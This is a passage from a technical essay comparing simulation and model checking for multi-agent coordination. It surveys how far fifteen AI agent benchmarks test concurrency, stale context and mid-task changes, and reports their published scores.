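Khan's proofs cover the runtime, the software that coordinates the agents' reads and writes. They don't cover the model's judgement, so an agent can still misunderstand a contract after reading its latest version.

TLC's checks also don't cover anything missing from the TLA+ description. Suppose a receptionist takes phone bookings on an older screen that doesn't check whether the room is free. If the description leaves out the receptionist, TLC will still find no double bookings.

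The real program may differ from the description, too. In *S-Bus*, also by Khan, TLC searched 20.8 million states with three agents and found no violation, but Khan only tested, and did not prove, that the program matches the description.

### The choice for a small team

| | Simulation | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| What the team writes | Simulated tools, a clock and faults | A description of the states and steps, and a rule to check |
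| What runs | The real harness, with live, scripted or recorded model outputs | Only the description |
| Orders it covers | Those that the chosen seeds produce | All of them, for a small number of agents and steps |
| What it finds best | Bugs in the code, including timeouts and retries | Flaws in the design of locks, version checks and retries |
| What it misses | Faults that nobody simulated | Code that doesn't match the description |

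FoundationDB's simulator took 18 months to build, according to WarpStream, but a small team can now start from existing tools. S2 built much of its simulator on open-source software, as it explains in *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust*. The company had to control the order of execution, randomness, time, and communication with anything outside the simulation. For Go programs, the package *dst* (2026) provides a simulated clock, seeded randomness and places to inject faults. Adding these to an existing harness can still take a lot of work, because any code that reads the real clock directly makes runs unrepeatable.

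Simulating agents with live models also takes a lot of inference time. FoundationDB runs tens of thousands of simulations every night. For agents, 10,000 runs with 40 model outputs each, at five seconds per output, would take 23 days of inference if run one after another. A small team would therefore have to use scripted or recorded outputs for most seeds and the live model for only a few.

A small TLA+ description needs no LLM inference and can expose a design flaw before anyone writes the code. Proving that a complete program matches its description takes far more work. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues did this for two distributed systems in *IronFleet* (2015) and estimated that it took about 3.7 person-years, including developing the method.

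If a team's agents only call a service that already offers "book this room if it is free", the team has little coordination logic of its own to model, so simulation is a better use of its time. A team that designs its own locks or retry rules should check the design in TLA+ first.

The two methods also work together. *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025) combines a formal model with a deterministic simulator that can take recorded sequences of steps as input. An agent team could similarly run the real harness in a simulator, replay the five-state path to the double booking, and check whether the calendar accepts the second booking.

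## How much concurrency current evaluations contain

In most widely used agent benchmarks, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, call such tests "synchronous and agent-driven". An agent can spend ten minutes on a decision and nothing will have changed in the meantime, so it can't act on an outdated check or have its update overwritten by another writer.

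### Fifteen benchmarks compared

The first ten benchmarks in the table below are the older ones. OSWorld, AgentDojo, WorkBench and AIOpsLab came up earlier. In SWE-bench, agents fix issues reported on GitHub. WebArena consists of working copies of common kinds of website. In τ-bench, a customer service agent helps a simulated customer. AppWorld and ToolSandbox simulate everyday apps, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model writes correct tool calls.

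The other five are newer. Gaia2 simulates a phone whose apps keep receiving messages and updates. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) disrupts the agent's plan with a sudden change partway through each task. In *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a main agent manages a team of subagents, and in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents add different features to the same program. Async-RBench, described earlier, covers late, stale and duplicate subagent reports.

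The comparison covers five questions:

1. Can anything change without the agent acting? (Messages and reports from other agents count.)
2. Can it change while the model is thinking?
3. Do tool calls overlap in time?
4. Does anyone else write to the state the agent is using?
5. Does the test control the order of events?

| Benchmark | 1. Change without the agent | 2. Change during thinking | 3. Overlapping calls | 4. Second writer | 5. Controlled order |
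|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, WebArena, τ-bench, AppWorld, ToolSandbox, AgentDojo, BFCL, WorkBench | No | No | No | No | No |
| OSWorld, AIOpsLab | Incidental | Incidental | No | No | No |
| Gaia2 | Yes | Yes | Not by default | Scripted events | By time |
| STT-Arena | Yes | No | No | Scripted events | By condition |
| Async-RBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, separate workspaces | By task progress |
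| ClawArena-Team | Yes | Subagents only | Yes | Possible | Updates only |
| CooperBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, separate copies | No |

The answers for the ten older benchmarks are based on later papers. Froger and colleagues describe six of them as synchronous. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSWorld as static, and *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentDojo as a source of static tasks. Lyu and colleagues describe the tasks in WorkBench and AIOpsLab. "Incidental" means that real software keeps running in the background. A window may finish loading in OSWorld, or Kubernetes may restart a service in AIOpsLab, but neither benchmark builds its tasks around such changes. The third column covers only overlap that the benchmark itself requires, since a harness can run calls in parallel on almost any benchmark.

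Five of the 15 benchmarks include planned changes that the agent didn't cause, and in four of those something can change while the model is thinking. Three benchmarks have overlapping calls, and four control at least part of the order of events. Gaia2 and STT-Arena have a scripted second writer, and ClawArena-Team allows one. None of the 15 is built around two agents writing to the same live state, and none searches through different orders.

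These counts describe only this sample, which isn't random. It includes several recent benchmarks because they contain concurrent events, so such events are probably less common across all agent benchmarks. The sample also leaves out the private tests that AI companies run before a release.

Comparisons in two papers allow narrower counts. Hui and colleagues list 17 earlier tool-use benchmarks, of which 13 have a static environment or none at all, and four run in realistic time. Zeng and colleagues compare eight benchmarks, including their own, and find two that deliver subagents' results while the main agent is still working. Neither comparison covers second writers.

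Coding agents overlap far more in use than in tests. Subramanian and colleagues cite a finding that agents' pull requests were open at the same time in 40.2% of repositories. But only 7.38% of the 577,045 overlapping pairs of pull requests they collected changed a file in common. Benchmarks that run one agent at a time therefore leave out a common situation, although most of the overlapping work probably doesn't collide.

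### Parallel calls that cannot conflict

BFCL has two categories for parallel tool calls, so a good score might seem to show that a model avoids the conflicts between calls described earlier. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, explain what the categories contain. They write a task as a set of calls C and a set of dependencies E, where each entry in E means that one call needs another's result. In both parallel categories of the single-turn test,

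|C| > 1 and E = ∅

A request of this kind might ask for the weather in two cities, which the agent can look up in either order. The scoring compares the structure of the model's output with a reference answer, without running the calls. Even if two calls updated the same customer record, E would still be empty because neither call would need the other's result, and the lost update would never happen because the calls don't run.

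Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% and 89.5% in the two categories, which shows that it can batch calls that belong together. When GPT-4o mini launched a database in Khan's test, it instead had to avoid batching dependent calls. A benchmark could measure this skill by mixing both kinds of request and penalizing models that batch dependent calls.

Running many benchmark tasks at once doesn't create conflicts if the tasks don't share any state, so Lyu and colleagues had to write second agents by hand for WorkBench and AIOpsLab.

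### Gaia2 and the cost of thinking

Gaia2 comes closest to a live environment. It has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with 12 apps, such as email, a calendar and a taxi service. A scenario works like this:

1. Its designers lay out a set of events, such as a friend's reply or a cancelled order. Each event happens at a fixed time or after other events.
2. The agent receives a request. The clock keeps running while the model generates its answer, and events take effect in the meantime.
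3. At the start of the agent's next step, the harness adds any waiting notifications to its context. By default, these cover messages, calendar changes by other people, orders and taxis, but not a new flat on the rental app.
4. An agent with nothing to do can call a wait function. The simulation then jumps from event to event, so hours pass in minutes.
5. A verifier compares every action that changed something with a reference solution. It checks that actions came after their prerequisites and within the allowed time.

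To keep server outages from distorting the results, Froger and colleagues pause the simulation during each response and then move the clock forward by the time the response took. This is realistic, but the order of events can vary even with a fixed seed. If the model takes eight seconds on one run and twelve on the next, an email due after ten seconds arrives after its decision on the first run and before it on the second.

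Gaia2 came out in September 2025. In the February 2026 paper about it, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best score, completing 42.1% of scenarios. On the scenarios that depend on timing, it completed none:

| Model | Ordinary multi-step tasks | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |
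| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 did better on ordinary tasks but worse on timed ones. When Froger and colleagues paused the clock while the models generated their responses, GPT-5's score on the timed tasks rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

A typical timed task is to message some colleagues, wait three minutes for an answer, and order a taxi if nobody replies. A slow agent acts too late, so most of the gain from stopping the clock probably comes from meeting deadlines, which depends on speed rather than interleaving. Since GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the tasks with the clock stopped, speed wasn't its only problem.

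Gaia2's adaptability tasks come closer to testing for stale context. In one, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and has to change the calendar entry if the friend then suggests another time. GPT-5 completed 40.4% of the adaptability tasks. By default, however, the agent gets a notification of the friend's message, and reacting correctly to a notification is easier than noticing a change without one.

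The standard harness makes one tool call per step. Froger and colleagues also tried a harness that makes calls in parallel, which saved time and tokens but didn't raise scores. They acknowledge that some of the timed scenarios need several actions within a short window, which the standard harness can't fully handle.

Yang and colleagues report newer scores in the DynaWeave paper. GPT-5.5 averaged 56.4% over five groups of tasks, about 8 points above GPT-5's 48.2% on the same groups. GPT-5's 42.1% covers seven groups, so it isn't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 55.0% on adaptability but only 4.4% on the timed tasks. The paper has no results for the strongest current models.

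### What a change partway through a task does

In STT-Arena's 227 tasks, the environment changes as soon as a certain condition holds. For example, prices may change before an agent told to buy the cheapest flight has bought it. To make sure each change mattered, Hui and colleagues ran a plan that ignored it and kept the task only if the plan failed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 35.39% of tasks. Even with eight attempts at each task and only one success needed, no model tested reached 50%.

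Hui and colleagues also made static versions of the tasks by removing the changes and restoring the original success criteria. All four models they compared did better on the static versions, and they ranked in a different order. The main text shows the size of the gap only in a chart.

This does not by itself show that the models fail because of the order of events, since a blocked road or a broken tool may make a task harder whenever it appears. What's missing is a comparison with a version in which the change has already happened when the agent starts. If the agent fails that version too, the new situation itself is too hard for it.

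A benchmark can be described as "dynamic" even if its changes involve no concurrency. In MCPEvol-Bench, Liu, Hu and colleagues altered the tools on 123 servers between runs, for example by adding parameters or replacing functions, but left them alone during each run. Task performance still fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some failures in STT-Arena also give the agent a sign that something is wrong. In what Hui and colleagues call stale-state execution, the agent keeps to its old plan after the environment has changed. In their example, an agent repeatedly tries the same blocked route. The agents in the canary case had no such sign.

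DynaWeave is a method for adding changes to existing static tasks. A change can happen after a particular tool call, at a set time on a simulated clock, or at random with a fixed seed. For example, another guest can take a hotel room just after the agent has seen that it is free, the same gap between check and use as in the earlier examples. The agent may get full, partial, or no notice of the change. The builders alter the scoring only where the change affects what counts as correct, and for each change they check that the old solution now fails and an adapted one passes.

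Yang and colleagues used the method to train models, not to measure how much mid-task changes hurt them. They made 2,095 scenarios from four sources, including AgentDojo and ToolSandbox, and trained three small Qwen3.5 models on successful runs. Their nearest measurement of the effect of a disruption comes from another benchmark, ToolMaze, which makes tools fail on purpose. GPT-5.5 completed this share of its tasks:

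| What happens to the tools | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No failure | 70.0% |
| Temporary failure with an error message | 67.3% |
| Permanent failure with an error message | 26.8% |
| Temporary wrong output, no error message | 16.8% |
| Permanent wrong output, no error message | 14.0% |

These are faults, not races, but the two temporary cases are still relevant. The tool recovers in both. GPT-5.5 did almost as well as with no failure when it got an error message, but it had less than a quarter as many successes when it didn't, presumably because nothing prompted it to call the tool again. An agent with stale context gets just as little warning, and an old value may be harder to spot than a corrupted one because it was once correct.

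Training on DynaWeave's scenarios helped, but the gains seem to come largely from generally better tool use. The smallest model's score on ToolMaze rose about 10 points with failures and about 11 without. The middle model gained 4 points with failures and 8 without, and the largest gained about 2 in both conditions. On Gaia2's timed tasks, the trained models scored between 0 and 1%.

### Teams that work on separate copies

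CooperBench has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task gives two agents one feature apiece. The agents work at the same time in separate containers and can message each other at any time. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent adding both features.

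This gap measures teamwork more than concurrency, because the single agent sees both descriptions while each agent in the pair sees only its own. A fairer serial comparison would start the second agent on the first one's finished code, which CooperBench doesn't do. CooperBench also counts a merge conflict as a failure unless it is trivial enough for a small model to resolve. In practice, one of the agents would get a chance to resolve the conflict, as in CAID.

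Since neither agent can touch the other's copy, timing matters only through their messages. Some messages arrived too late to influence a decision. Khatua and colleagues also found that letting agents communicate substantially reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate, so much of the difficulty had other causes, such as agents not doing what they had said they would and making wrong assumptions about what their partner was doing.

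ClawArena-Team comes closer to shared state. A main agent creates subagents, decides which folders each may open, and can run them in parallel or in the background. Two subagents with access to the same folder could overwrite each other's files, but none of the ten requirements for a task involves such a conflict, and the score has no separate component for it. The score combines task completion, how sparingly the main agent grants permissions, and whether it picks the right kind of subagent.

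The benchmark also has 72 groups of file updates, which arrive before 44 of its 258 rounds and never during a round. Xiong and colleagues report that agents sometimes acknowledged a correction but failed to apply it in their work. This is not a concurrency failure, because the update was complete before the round began.

The amount of overlapping work depends on the model being tested. Across the 12 models, only 13% of the 5,564 recorded launches put a subagent in the background. Another 14% were workflows, which can run several subagents in parallel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used background runs most often, for 28% of its launches, while Gemma 4 31B used them for 3%. If a benchmark leaves this choice to the agent, it tests models that use background runs less often under less concurrency, which makes scores harder to compare.

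### Why most tests stay sequential

The most obvious advantage of sequential tests is that someone else can repeat them. Zeng and colleagues built a controller for Async-RBench because subagents' results otherwise arrive at unpredictable times, making it hard to compare responses between runs or agents. Even Lyu and colleagues, who wanted their agents to collide, discarded and repeated any trial in which the model provider slowed down or dropped the connection.

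Scores from sequential tests are also easier to interpret. GPT-5's 0.0% on Gaia2's timed tasks reflects the speed of the service as well as the model's ability, and the same model might do much better on faster hardware. SWE-bench gives a slow answer the same credit as a fast one, so its scores depend only on the model and its harness.

Testing different orders of events is also expensive. One run of Claude Fable 5 through ClawArena-Team cost about $93 for the main agent. Trying six orders in every scenario would cost about $560, and repeating runs to account for the model's randomness would add to that.

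Concurrency also introduces bugs into the test itself. One ClawArena-Team scenario has a deadlock in its asynchronous code, of a kind that can't occur in a sequential harness. The scenario stalled with Claude Opus 4.8 but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Xiong and colleagues filled in Claude Fable 5's result with a time-limited run of Opus 4.8, which completed one of six rounds. They acknowledge that this lowered Fable's score for the scenario.

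A concurrency test needs sequential results as a baseline, because we can't learn about races from a task that the agent fails even when nothing else is happening. If a model completes 40% of a benchmark's tasks in sequential tests, the other 60% are of little use for finding races.

Cost and the need for a baseline are reasons to run sequential tests first, but not to run only sequential tests. The other difficulties don't justify that either, because they arise mainly when a test leaves the timing to chance.

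### Controlled delivery

A test can keep much of a sequential benchmark's repeatability by controlling when each change arrives. Async-RBench does this by timing the changes according to the task's progress, and it uses batched runs as a baseline.

DynaWeave's simulated clock achieves something similar. Each tool call has a fixed duration, and the clock moves only when the agent makes a call:

c_{k+1} = c_k + d(a_k)

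Here c_k is the time before the agent's k-th call, a_k is that call, and d(a_k) is its duration. An event scheduled for time c_e happens at the first break between calls when the clock has reached c_e and the event's other conditions hold. Suppose a search takes 5 seconds, a price comparison takes 10, and a room is scheduled to sell out at 12 seconds. Any agent that searches and then compares will lose the room after the comparison, regardless of whose servers it runs on.

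The drawback of this repeatability is that thinking takes no simulated time, so an agent that deliberates for five minutes before booking faces the same risk as one that answers at once. Gaia2 counts thinking time, which makes its runs less repeatable. A simulator could come closer to combining repeatability with realistic thinking time by advancing its clock a fixed amount for every token the model generates. The speed of the provider's servers would then no longer matter, but a model that thinks longer would still leave more time for the world to change.

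Controlled delivery takes little more compute than an ordinary run, because each task still has one order of events. Adding the comparison missing from STT-Arena would roughly triple the number of runs, because the tester would run each task with the change before the agent starts, while it is working, and after it finishes. An agent that fails only when the change comes while it is working has an interleaving-dependent failure. When there is one agent and one change to its surroundings, these three runs, repeated to allow for randomness, are enough to look for such a failure. Testing two agents that write to the same calendar requires a scheduler like the one described earlier, and none of the 15 benchmarks has one.
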